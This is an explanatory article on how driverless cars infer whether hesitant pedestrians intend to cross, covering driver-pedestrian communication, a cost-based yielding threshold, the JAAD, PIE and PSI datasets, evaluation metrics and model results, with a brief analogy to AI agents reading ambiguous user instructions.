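# How driverless cars read hesitant pedestrians, and what this teaches about inferring intent in general-purpose AI agents

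## What must a driverless car work out when someone hesitates at the kerb?

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, with no human driver responsible at that moment. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers. Engineers and psychologists have spent about a decade studying how an AV can predict what a pedestrian will do, how it can show the pedestrian what it will do, and how the two settle who goes first. All three problems are harder when the pedestrian hesitates.

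At a crosswalk without traffic lights, a woman has put one foot on the road and stopped. She is looking at a robotaxi 30 metres away that is doing 30 kilometres an hour. At that speed the car will reach her in 3.6 seconds. A firm but comfortable stop takes about 12 metres, so the software has roughly two seconds to decide whether to stop before it would have to brake harshly.

In that time the car has to judge whether she is about to walk. She is also judging the car, and may walk or stay depending on how she interprets its speed. One of them has to go first, and nobody is there to tell them which. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes the same problem from an engineer's perspective. A car has to interpret the other party's behaviour, communicate its own intention, and estimate how the other party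 will react to its plans.

A single encounter can go wrong on all of these counts. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four waiting to cross an American residential street where there was no crossing. As a driverless car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they finally began to walk, the car began to move, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The clip comes from 18 hours of footage that enthusiasts had posted on YouTube, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that people can want to cross without wanting to go first.

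### Why people stop with one foot in the road

The woman at the crosswalk may have paused for any of several reasons, which look the same from outside for a second or two. She may not have decided whether to cross, perhaps because she is judging the gap or checking a map on her phone. She may have decided to cross but doubt that the car will let her. Or she may not want to cross at all, because she has stepped off the kerb to see past a parked van or is the passenger this robotaxi has come to collect.

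A pedestrian's doubt that a driver will yield is often reasonable. Schneider, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2019) observed 20 Milwaukee intersections without signals or stop signs on the main road. Drivers yielded on only 60 of the 364 occasions (16%) when they could have yielded to a pedestrian who wanted to cross. Someone who has learned to cross in that city has good reason to wait until a car has almost stopped.

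A hesitant pedestrian judges whether a car will yield mostly by how it moves. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) cites earlier findings that pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign of yielding, and that a car stopping well short of the crosswalk looks more like it is yielding than one stopping close to it. If the gap starts to look too small, they may abandon a tentative crossing and return to the kerb. Their expectations also matter. Tzigieras (2025) modelled people's beliefs about whether a vehicle was stopping, and found that a model based only on what they could observe did poorly when the vehicle held a constant speed. He suggests that people rely on prior knowledge while the car is far away and on visible slowing as it gets near.

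A smooth-driving AV may therefore give hesitant pedestrians less information. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, searched overhead video of intersections in Washington, D.C. for hesitation near left-turning vehicles. They counted a case when a pedestrian moved forward at more than 0.5 metres per second, slowed for several video frames and then sped up again, all with a turning vehicle within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, 14 with human drivers and 9 with AVs. In several of the AV cases, the pedestrian began slowing as the car entered the intersection and kept slowing although the car made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suspect that the car looked as if it would not yield because it did not visibly brake. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on nine speed traces, and nobody interviewed the pedestrians. Their definition also excludes anyone who stopped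 because they did not want to cross, since it counts only people who kept walking.

*Crossing intention* is a person's present wish or goal to cross, which no camera can record, while *crossing action* is the observable event of stepping into the road and crossing in front of the vehicle. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) criticise the literature for treating the two as interchangeable, and say that most papers on "intention prediction" really predict actions. In their example, someone wants to reach a shop across the road. Traffic may delay her or send her to the next set of lights, but her goal stays the same until her errand changes. This account suits both the person who doubts the car and the bystander. It is less helpful for someone undecided, who has no settled goal to estimate.

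Confusing the two causes a practical problem. In Milwaukee, the driver kept going past someone who wanted to cross on 304 of the 364 occasions. A camera on one of those cars would usually have recorded a person who did not cross in front of it. Software trained on enough such footage will learn that people who stand like this stay where they are, even though the traffic kept them there.

An AV traditionally does this work in separate stages. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as an adult 30 metres ahead with one foot past the kerb and head turned towards the car. Prediction software assigns probabilities to what each might do next, and planning software picks the car's path and speed. Some newer systems train these stages together as a single network, but in either design, if prediction comes before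 planning, the estimate of what the woman will do cannot depend on what the car is about to do. This is a problem if she doubts the car, because her next move then depends on what the car does.

### How drivers and pedestrians communicate

Removing the driver leaves what Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, call a "social interaction void". The size of that void depends on what drivers and pedestrians were communicating to each other. They communicate *implicitly* through movement, as when a car brakes or a person steps towards the kerb, and *explicitly* through signals that serve only to communicate, such as a wave, a honk or a flash of the headlights.

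Explicit cues are rare. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, placed observers at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, and analysed 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Pedestrians looked towards the vehicle in 89% of cases, and on average across the sites 80% slowed or stopped before crossing. Two thirds did so even at a zebra crossing in Munich, where they had priority.

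The figure for slowing matters most here. The observers picked people whose path suggested that they were going to cross, and most of those people paused first. A pause at the kerb is a normal part of crossing the road, and on its own it is weak evidence that somebody means to stay. (The study cannot say how often people with no wish to cross pause in the same way, because the observers were not looking for them.)

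Eye contact is harder to judge. Lee and colleagues dropped it from their checklist after pilot runs because observers on the pavement could not establish it with certainty. In an online survey reported in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), 66% of pedestrians said they try to make eye contact with drivers, and 79% thought they could do so through a windscreen. They were then shown photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine kinds of light, and asked where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres about 60% were. When people did give a definite answer, they were right only 60% of the time. By the end, the share who believed they could see through a windscreen had fallen to 53%. Still photographs on a home computer are a poor substitute for a street, and I would not rely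 on the exact percentages. But the distances matter, because a car 30 metres away at 20 miles an hour is only a little over three seconds away, and most people have already decided what to do by then.

Looking still conveys information, though more from the pedestrian to the driver than the other way round. In *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that in more than 90% of cases, pedestrians at the point of crossing used some form of attention, mainly a look towards the approaching vehicle, to signal that they meant to cross. Pedestrians nodded or gestured with their hands in 15% of cases, usually in response to something the driver had done, to thank or acknowledge the driver or to signal that the driver should go first.

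If pedestrians rarely see the driver, they may not notice when there isn't one. The newer experiments brought together in Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* suggest this. In one, the driver was hidden so that the car appeared driverless, and only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified it as automated. In another, 30% of cyclists noticed the empty seat unprompted, and 98% did once the experimenters asked. A robotaxi with sensors on its roof, however, is easier to recognise as automated.

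The same editorial also suggests that traffic is not always silent. Pipkorn and colleagues (2025) tracked movement, gaze and waving in American encounters, and found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of them, usually near the start. Later in the encounters, only one side was still giving cues. Across the studies Lee and Domeyer review, movement comes first, and explicit cues become more frequent as the driver and pedestrian get closer.

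The setting also matters. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2022) found no significant effect of one party's behaviour on the other's at traffic lights and stop signs, where the signal or sign had already determined who should go first. *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain observed behaviour. The pedestrian's pausing was among the features that mattered at designated crossings such as zebras, while distance and mutual gaze mattered more where people crossed away from any marking.

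*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) analysed video of drivers who yielded and found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers used them to sort out who should go, and pedestrians used them to say thank you. Low speed alone seems to make less difference than ambiguity. *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and Madigan, 2020) covered 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park. According to the University of Leeds' *The interACT project*, explicit communication was only marginally more common there than on the street.

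The low average in Lee and colleagues' count is a poor guide to cases like the woman with one foot in the road. People settle most encounters through movement before anyone needs to wave, and the remaining encounters disproportionately involve someone who has hesitated. A robotaxi has no driver to wave, so designers have tried putting lights and text on the outside of the car.

### When the car should yield

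Suppose the prediction software puts the probability that she will cross at *p*. If the car yields and she stays where she is, it has made a needless stop, at a cost C_stop. If it drives on and she crosses, it has failed to yield, at a cost C_hit. The expected cost of yielding is then (1 − *p*) × C_stop, and the expected cost of driving on is *p* × C_hit. Yielding is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

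If the loss is 1 for stopping needlessly and 99 for failing to yield when she crosses (C_hit), the threshold is 0.01. At a 5% chance that she crosses, the expected loss is 4.95 for driving on and 0.95 for yielding, so the car should yield even though she will probably stay put. These values are invented, and C_hit has to average over everything that can follow a failure to yield, from a person jumping back to a death. But the threshold stays close to zero as long as hitting someone is far worse than stopping for no reason.

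A planner with a threshold of 0.01 needs software that can distinguish a one-in-200 chance that a person will cross from a one-in-50 chance. Most people who pause at a kerb will have a chance of crossing well above both. The planner gains little from software that only predicts whether a person is more likely than not to cross, even if it is usually right.

A needless stop does have drawbacks. Rasouli and Tsotsos retell the case of a very cautious driver, often hesitant at stop and yield signs, who had four accidents in four years and was legally at fault in none. In three of them, another vehicle hit her from behind. The drawbacks also grow with every second the car stands still, which the simple formula leaves out. On the approach, the car can slow down for all three kinds of hesitation. Once stopped, it has to tell them apart, because an undecided person needs time, a doubtful one needs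 a clear sign that the car will stay where it is, and a person who does not want to cross needs it to leave.

The law may require the car to yield regardless of the estimate. California's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, as published by Public.Law, requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection. Drivers must also take due care and slow down when approaching anyone in a crosswalk. Pedestrians' duties include not stepping suddenly into the path of a vehicle that is too close to stop, and not delaying traffic unnecessarily. Critics of the robotaxi company Waymo have accused its cars of failing to yield at crosswalks as required. A planner can treat the duty to yield as a fixed constraint and use the threshold only where that duty does not apply.

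Even then the car may have to infer what she wants. Oregon counts a pedestrian as crossing once any part of the body, or a wheelchair, cane or crutch, moves onto the roadway in a crosswalk "with the intent to proceed" (FindLaw, *Oregon Revised Statutes Oregon Vehicle Code § 811.028*). The woman's foot is on the roadway, so whether the driver has a duty to stop for her depends on her intent, which nobody can see.

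A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out varied tasks for a user. It has to make a similar inference. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out an old project folder, sees the list of files it proposes to delete, and replies "hm, the March ones too?" She may be undecided, she may want the files gone but doubt that the agent has picked the right ones, or she may want to keep them. The same calculation applies, with a needless question in place of a needless stop and a lost month of work in place of a collision. Unlike a car, the agent can ask her in plain words and wait an hour for the answer without blocking a street. But the harm a mistake can do varies widely between tasks, so no single threshold suits them all, and the agent has no vehicle code to fall back on when its estimate is poor.

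## How do machines predict whether a pedestrian will cross?

Most research systems make a yes-or-no prediction. They take about half a second of video from a forward-facing camera on the car and estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step out in front of it one to two seconds later. The best published accuracy is above 90%, but a model given only the recording car's speed achieves much of that accuracy.

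### From video to a probability

The software first has to find the person. A detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian in each frame. A tracker then gives each person a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. Darkness disrupts both steps. When *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) ran a YOLO detector on night-time dashcam video, the software sometimes lost a pedestrian and then gave the same person a new number.

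The system then describes the person and the scene in a form that a neural network can use. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical model. For each frame, the model takes in four numbers for the box around the pedestrian, 36 for the pedestrian's pose and one for the car's speed. It also uses four images: a colour crop of the pedestrian, a depth map of that crop, a depth map of the whole scene, and a map that labels every pixel with a category such as road, pavement or vehicle.

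The network combines 16 such frames, which at 30 frames per second is 0.53 seconds of video. A single frame can show a foot over the kerb, but not whether the foot is moving. The network outputs a probability that the pedestrian will cross. To score the network, researchers count any probability above a cut-off, usually 0.5, as "will cross".

The *time to event* is the number of seconds between the end of the video the model receives and the moment the person starts to cross. For people who never cross, researchers use the last frame in which the person is visible instead of that moment. Most papers set the time to event at one to two seconds. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 8 to 17 metres in that time, and one second doesn't leave it enough room to stop comfortably. Accuracy falls as the forecast gets longer. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?*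 (Achaji, Moreau and colleagues, 2021) reports 93% accuracy at 1 to 1.3 seconds and close to 80% at 2 to 2.3 seconds.

The standard tests use the bounding boxes supplied with the datasets, so the scores don't reflect the mistakes a detector would make on the road.

### The footage behind the scores

Two datasets dominate the field. Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) has 346 short clips, about an hour and a half of video, from North America and Europe in varied weather. Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) has six hours of continuous video from Toronto, all in clear weather. PIE gives the car's speed as a number, while JAAD only sorts the car's motion into five categories, such as "stopped" and "accelerating". PIE also records what human observers thought each pedestrian wanted to do, but the standard test scores models only on predicting whether the person crossed.

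Researchers use two versions of the JAAD dataset. The smaller version has 648 cases, of which 402 (62%) end in a crossing, according to *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). The full version adds every other visible pedestrian, which lowers the share to 19% (490 of 2,580). In the PIE dataset, 28% of cases end in a crossing (512 of 1,842).

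Takken and You count three night clips in JAAD and none in PIE. PIE also has no rain or snow. Both datasets were filmed entirely in North America and Europe, so neither covers streets where cars, motorbikes, carts and pedestrians share the same space with few markings. Human drivers were at the wheel throughout, so no pedestrian in the footage was deciding whether to trust an AV.

Both datasets contain people who hesitate, but anyone who was still waiting when the driver passed counts as a "no".

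### What accuracy, F1 and AUC measure

Suppose 100 pedestrians are standing near the road and 20 of them cross, roughly the share in the full version of JAAD. A model that always predicts "will not cross" is 80% accurate, but it misses every person the car needed to stop for. A second model correctly predicts 16 of the 20 crossings, misses the other 4, and raises 14 false alarms. Its accuracy is 82%, only two points higher, even though it is far more useful to the car.

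*F1* separates them. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted crossings that happen (16 of 30, or 0.53), with *recall*, the share of real crossings that the model predicts (16 of 20, or 0.80):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second model has an F1 of 0.64, and the first has 0. On the real datasets, always answering "no" would be right for 72% of cases in PIE and 81% in the full JAAD, so an accuracy of 85% on JAAD is only about four percentage points better than always answering "no".

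*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of crossing to a randomly chosen person who crossed than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUC does not depend on the probability cut-off used to predict a crossing.

AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. But halving them could change what a car does. If a car yields whenever the chance of crossing is above 1%, an estimate of 1.5% would drop to 0.75% and the car would drive on. Such a car needs *calibration*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often people really cross. Papers in this field rarely report calibration.

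### How TrajFusionNet+ works

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes one of the strongest current models, which uses the pedestrian's bounding boxes, the car's speed and the video frames as inputs.

The model starts by predicting where the pedestrian's box will be, and how fast the car will be going, in each of the next 60 frames. It does this with a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each element of a sequence against all the others. Landry and Akhloufi trained this part first, on 49,527 sequences from PIE.

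Another part of the model describes the layout of the scene. Segmentation software labels the pixels in four of the frames, and the model builds a small graph from each one, with the pedestrian at the centre. The seven other points in the graph are the two largest of the other pedestrians, the two largest vehicles, the middle of the road, and the nearest points of the road and the pavement. The graph records the distance and angle from the pedestrian to each of them. The model therefore builds different graphs for someone at the kerb and someone in a shop doorway, even if they have the same posture.

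Another transformer processes the past and predicted boxes and speeds together with these graphs. In parallel, an image network processes the same four frames with the past and predicted boxes drawn onto them, so it can relate the expected path to a crosswalk or a parked van. The last few layers merge the two results into a prediction. This takes 197 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, not counting detection and tracking. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 1.6 metres in that time.

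Landry and Akhloufi trained and tested the model on each dataset separately, repeated this without the car's speed, and then trained a single model on both datasets together. The joint model could not use speed because JAAD has no numerical speed data.

| Test footage | Training | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | PIE only | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| PIE | PIE only, no car speed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
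| PIE | PIE and JAAD, no car speed | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JAAD (full) | JAAD only | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| JAAD (full) | JAAD only, no car speed | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| JAAD (full) | PIE and JAAD, no car speed | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On PIE, the full model matches the best accuracy and F1 among the 16 models compared. Its F1 is 0.01 higher than its predecessor's on each dataset.

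On PIE, removing the car's speed from the inputs accounts for more than half of the drop in F1 between the first version and the joint one. On JAAD, removing speed makes little difference, and joint training causes most of the drop. The joint model misses 38% of the people who cross, compared with 18% for the full model trained on JAAD alone. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, because it is 0.89 for both models.

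Older models did worse in the joint test. One, published in 2022, marked nearly every pedestrian in JAAD as crossing, and its accuracy there fell to 0.20. Landry and Akhloufi attribute the general decline partly to the missing speed data and partly to overfitting, meaning the models had learned the peculiarities of one set of footage.

### Do the models work on footage from elsewhere?

Joint training is a mild test, because the model has still learned from both datasets. Gesnouin and colleagues ran a harder test by training eleven models on one dataset and testing them on the other, with the same task, the same length of video and no car speed data. Every model did worse on the other dataset, whether it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses that predicted crossing as often as people actually cross.

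The models' ranking also changed. General-purpose video networks did about as well on unfamiliar footage as the specialised pedestrian models that had beaten them on the usual test. This suggests that part of the specialised models' advantage came from fitting one dataset better. Gesnouin and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, so their results do not show how TrajFusionNet+ would do under the same conditions. But switching datasets was a small change compared with real deployment, since both contain daytime footage from Western cities.

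They also measured calibration as the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. To approximate real-world conditions, they trained three copies of each model, one on each dataset (counting both versions of JAAD), and averaged their predictions. Averaged this way, two of the models had almost the same AUC (0.63 and 0.64) and F1 (0.37 and 0.38) on the full JAAD, but one had an average gap of 4 percentage points and the other 12. Even 4 points is large for a planner with a threshold near 1%, although the gap could be smaller in the cases where the model is most confident.

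Standard corrections do not fully solve this. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a held-out sample, gave the smallest average gap of the six methods tested when training and test footage matched (4.2 points). Under the averaging test, the gap doubled to 8.5. Starting with a network already trained on a large collection of sports videos helped more reliably, presumably because those videos are far more varied than footage of crossings.

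### What boxes and the car's speed can predict on their own

A simpler model gives some idea of how much the extra inputs add. Achaji and colleagues trained a transformer on bounding boxes alone, with no picture of the person, the road or the traffic lights. It reached an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.83 on PIE. TrajFusionNet+, which came five years later, also uses images, a scene graph and the car's speed, and scores 0.02 higher in accuracy and 0.04 higher in F1.

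Achaji and colleagues were suspicious of their result and checked it in two ways. They trained the model on a much larger simulated dataset, where it again reached about 90%. This rules out a quirk of PIE, but simulated pedestrians follow programmed rules, which may make them easy to predict. They also showed 26 people the moving boxes as black rectangles on a white screen. After some practice, the participants predicted the outcome correctly 70% of the time, and the best of them 88%. Half of the clips ended in a crossing, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the higher scores show that a box's movement carries information about what a person will do.

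The box around a pedestrian also carries information about the car. Its position and size are measured in the camera image, so it grows as the car approaches and stays the same size when the car has stopped for someone who is standing still. A model that receives only boxes can therefore infer roughly what the driver is doing.

The driver's behaviour is a strong clue. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the car's speed alone. It reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74 on PIE. Most crossings in PIE happened while the recording car was stationary or moving slowly, often because the driver had already seen the pedestrian and decided to let them cross. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that such a model appears to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

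They then tested five published models by shuffling one input at a time between cases and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell 9.1 points when they shuffled the bounding boxes, 5.1 for the car's speed, 4.7 for the image around the pedestrian and only 1.3 for body pose. The small drop for pose is discouraging for reading hesitation, which people show partly through a turned shoulder or a shift of weight. But it may be due more to poor pose estimates for distant or half-hidden people than to a lack of information in posture.

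In a more targeted swap, Azarmi and colleagues took cases where the person crossed as the car slowed down, and replaced the car's speeds with those from cases where it had kept a steady speed. AUC fell by 12.8%, although nothing about the pedestrians had changed. In the 17 cases where someone crossed while the car was accelerating, each of the five models predicted between 2 and 7 correctly. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise failure rate, but a warning would be most useful in these encounters.

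The car's speed is still a reasonable input, since pedestrians respond to it. But in recorded video, the speed trace looks the same whether the driver slowed because the person was about to cross or the person crossed because the driver slowed.

The difference matters when there is no human driver. If the robotaxi holds its speed as it approaches the woman at the crosswalk, a model trained on PIE will be more likely to predict that she won't cross, because drivers in Toronto who held their speed were mostly passing people who stayed where they were. A human driver who had noticed her might already be slowing. The robotaxi's speed reflects such a judgement only if its software has already made one, which is the predictor's job. If the model wrongly predicts that she will wait, the car could keep going, and its steady speed could then lead the model to repeat the mistake.

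Azarmi and colleagues tried replacing speed with how fast the distance between car and pedestrian was shrinking. The models became less sensitive to the swap, losing 6.9% in AUC instead of 12.8%, but their predictions did not improve. The new measure still depends on the car's speed, so it could weaken the shortcut but not remove it.

### Can vision-language models do better?

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images or video along with text and answers in text. It was trained on far more varied material than six hours of Toronto traffic, which might help it predict whether pedestrians will cross on unfamiliar streets.

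Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4V 16 frames with a red box around the pedestrian, and searched automatically for the best wording of the prompt. With a basic prompt, the model's accuracy on the validation clips was 0.54. Adding instructions to look at posture and body orientation raised it to 0.62, and adding a description of how the car's speed had changed raised it to 0.72. More than half of the improvement came from the speed description, which lets a model copy the driver's judgment about whether the pedestrian will cross.

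GPT-4V scored 0.74 on JAAD (126 test clips), 0.81 on PIE (719) and 0.74 on a smaller set of busy intersections (94). These results are mixed, although the paper concludes that vision-language models outperform specialised ones. The best specialised model reached 0.91 on PIE, and on the intersection set it differed from GPT-4V by about one clip. On JAAD, GPT-4V had the highest accuracy, but several specialised models had a higher F1.

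*VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) divides the work between two open models. Qwen3-VL 8B describes a single image from the front camera. GPT-OSS 20B then combines that description with a log of positions and speeds, compares it with six worked examples from PIE, and predicts whether the pedestrian will let the car go first. In 112 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, the system was right 92.3% of the time. The best conventional model was right 82.4% of the time, but it was trained on only 78 scenarios and tested on 34, so the comparison is hardly fair to it.

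Pu and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by how clear the pedestrian's behaviour was, which few studies do. Accuracy was 98.4% in the 63 clear cases, 91.4% in the 35 with mixed signals such as hesitation, and 71.4% (10 of 14) in the most ambiguous cases, which had false starts or changes of direction. The six worked examples raised the score in that last group by one scenario, or 7.1 points. The pedestrians were simulated too, so their false starts may not resemble those of real people. On 24 real clips from PIE, the system got 21 right and missed 2 of the 12 people who crossed. Those clips came from the same dataset as its worked examples, so they are a weak test of how it would do in another city.

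Takken and You tested newer models on night footage from NightSteps, which has 244 labelled pedestrians from Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. They chose 115 two-second clips and showed them to five licensed drivers, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people (average) | 88.17% | 80.21% | 85.62% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79.13% | 63.64% | 65.63% |
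| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.00% | 42.50% | 53.13% |
| Always answering "no" | 72.17% | 0% | 0% |

Always answering "no" does so well because only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed. Gemini was less accurate than that, while ChatGPT got eight more clips right. The people were clearly more accurate than both models, although there were only five raters and one person assigned all the correct answers.

The study has no daytime clips, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the dark. Takken and You did not run any specialised predictor on the clips. The task was easier than the standard one because each clip ran up to the moment when the person did or did not step out. A car that waited that long would have no time left to stop comfortably.

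Some of the errors had little to do with light. In Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came quickly out from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. All five people predicted a crossing, while both models correctly predicted that the pedestrian would not cross. In Madrid, a pedestrian stood still at the side of the road, and all the people and models predicted no crossing. The pedestrian was waiting for a traffic light that the clip did not show, and crossed when it turned green.

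## What is the right answer when observers cannot agree what the pedestrian wants?

The pedestrian in Madrid stood still because of a red light, and presumably wanted to cross the whole time. Researchers would have to stop somebody at the kerb and ask them to know for certain what they want. In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) asked observers instead.

### How researchers label what someone wants

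Each pedestrian in PIE appears, marked with a red arrow, in a clip of about three seconds that ends before any crossing begins. Viewers watched the clip once and answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip, and online workers in Canada and the United States added ten more answers for each. The label is the average of the answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

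JAAD's annotators labeled intention by a rule. They gave "no crossing intention" to every bystander, meaning anyone who did not interact with the recording car or seemed irrelevant to it, and "crossing intention" to everyone else. Rasouli and Kotseruba considered these labels too biased to use in their own tests of intention.

*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 196 encounters between cars and pedestrians, each 15 seconds long and drawn from a year of driving by 110 ordinary motorists. In each encounter, the car and the pedestrian were at some point on course to collide. Of 74 annotators with US driving licences, between 9 and 24 watched each video. They marked the pedestrian as "cross", "not cross" or "not sure" in every frame, and explained in writing each time they changed their answer.

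The question in PSI is also narrower than in PIE: does this person intend to cross in front of this car before it arrives? If the woman at the crosswalk plans to let the robotaxi pass before she crosses, the right answer is yes for PIE and no for PSI. Jing and colleagues take the distinction from philosophy and psychology, where a *future-directed* intention is a general plan and a *present-directed* one leads straight to action. She may change her mind about going now twice in a second, even though her general plan to cross will probably stay the same throughout the encounter.

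### How far the observers agree

Rasouli and colleagues report very high agreement on PIE. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. But these figures apply to the average of five or ten people's answers. For a single rater, the standard conversion gives about 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.57 online, so one online answer is a fairly noisy estimate of the group's answer.

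Only 10 clips averaged exactly "not sure". Some showed people at the kerb, or already on the road, who were busy with a phone or a companion. Bus stops near a crossing also confused viewers. Rasouli and colleagues put such borderline cases at about 3% of the dataset, but the figure depends on where one draws the border. When Rasouli and Kotseruba later divided the scale into thirds, 220 of 1,834 pedestrians (12%) fell in the middle third.

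Averaging also hides why a case scores in the middle. Fifteen viewers who all answer "not sure" produce the same 0.5 as a group split evenly between definite yes and definite no.

PSI keeps the separate answers. In 58% of its encounters, an average of less than 20% of annotators disagreed with the most common answer. In more than 30%, over half disagreed with it at some moment, so no answer had a majority. This can only happen when all three answers are in use, because with two, one always has at least half. The annotators therefore disagreed even about whether the case was clear enough to judge. Each annotator split an encounter into only 1.2 segments on average, so the disagreement was mainly between people who each gave one answer and kept to it.

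All of these votes measure what observers think. A dozen people can agree that a man at a bus stop wants to cross, and all be wrong. PIE allows a partial check, because it records who went on to cross in front of the car. Viewers failed to see a wish to cross in only 2 of those pedestrians. That is reassuring, although many of those crossings were in front of a stationary car, where the person's wishes are easier to read. No such check exists for the roughly 900 people who did not cross although viewers thought they wanted to.

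### Predicting what people want and what they do

To test the two tasks separately, Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four models built to predict crossing (SFGRU, PCPA, BiPed and PedFormer) on each in turn. The models saw half a second of video. For intention, they chose between "wants to cross", "does not want to cross" and "unsure", which correspond to the thirds of PIE's scale.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares a model gets right in each class, which stops the commonest class from dominating the result. The range across the four models on PIE was:

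| | Intention (three answers) | Crossing (two answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everybody | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Each half-second sample scored separately | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75–0.85 |
| All of a pedestrian's samples must agree | 0.27–0.31 | 0.61–0.76 |

Intention has a lower starting point because it has three possible answers, but this explains little of the gap. On intention, the models covered 12% to 18% of the distance between the score for always giving the same answer and a perfect score, compared with 50% to 70% on crossing. Their plain accuracy on intention was 0.70 to 0.76, but always answering "wants to cross" would score 0.75.

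The last row measures consistency. A pedestrian usually appears in several overlapping samples, and a model gets credit for that person only if it answers correctly on every one. Scored this way, all four models did worse on intention than giving the same answer every time. Rasouli and Kotseruba warn that forecasts that fluctuate within two seconds can make the car behave irrationally. If the planner acted on each change, the car would brake, release the brake and brake again in front of someone trying to judge its speed.

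Some changes in a model's answer may be correct, though. PIE gives each person one intention label for the whole clip, so a model that correctly detected a change of mind would be penalized. Frame-by-frame labels like PSI's would make it possible to distinguish correct changes from errors.

Standing people were harder to read than walking people, both for PedFormer and for human viewers. PedFormer's mean average precision on intention, which is higher when a model ranks the right cases first, was 0.42 for standing people and 0.54 for walking people. Random ranking would score 0.33 in both groups. Viewers were unsure about 15% of the standing samples and 9% of the walking ones, though most people standing at the kerb still looked to them as if they wanted to cross.

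Posture may help more in judging intention than in predicting crossing. SFGRU and PCPA, which use the pedestrian's pose as well as images of them, gave steadier predictions of intention, while PedFormer, which relies on movement, was the best at predicting crossing. Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that judging intention requires details such as head orientation and distance from the road. But the evidence is mixed, because PedFormer also had the highest balanced accuracy on intention.

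### What happens to the people in the middle

Rasouli and Kotseruba also trained PedFormer to predict crossing and intention together. It got both right on 63% of samples, only crossing right on 23%, only intention right on 11%, and neither right on the rest. It rarely answered "unsure". Their breakdown implies that it gave that answer for about 1 in 100 of the samples that viewers had found unclear.

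In the same breakdown, when viewers thought the person wanted to cross, about 36% of samples ended in a crossing in front of the car. The figure was about 9% when viewers were unsure, and almost zero when they thought the person did not want to cross. The viewers' votes therefore help predict behaviour, even though nobody knows whether they were right about what the person wanted.

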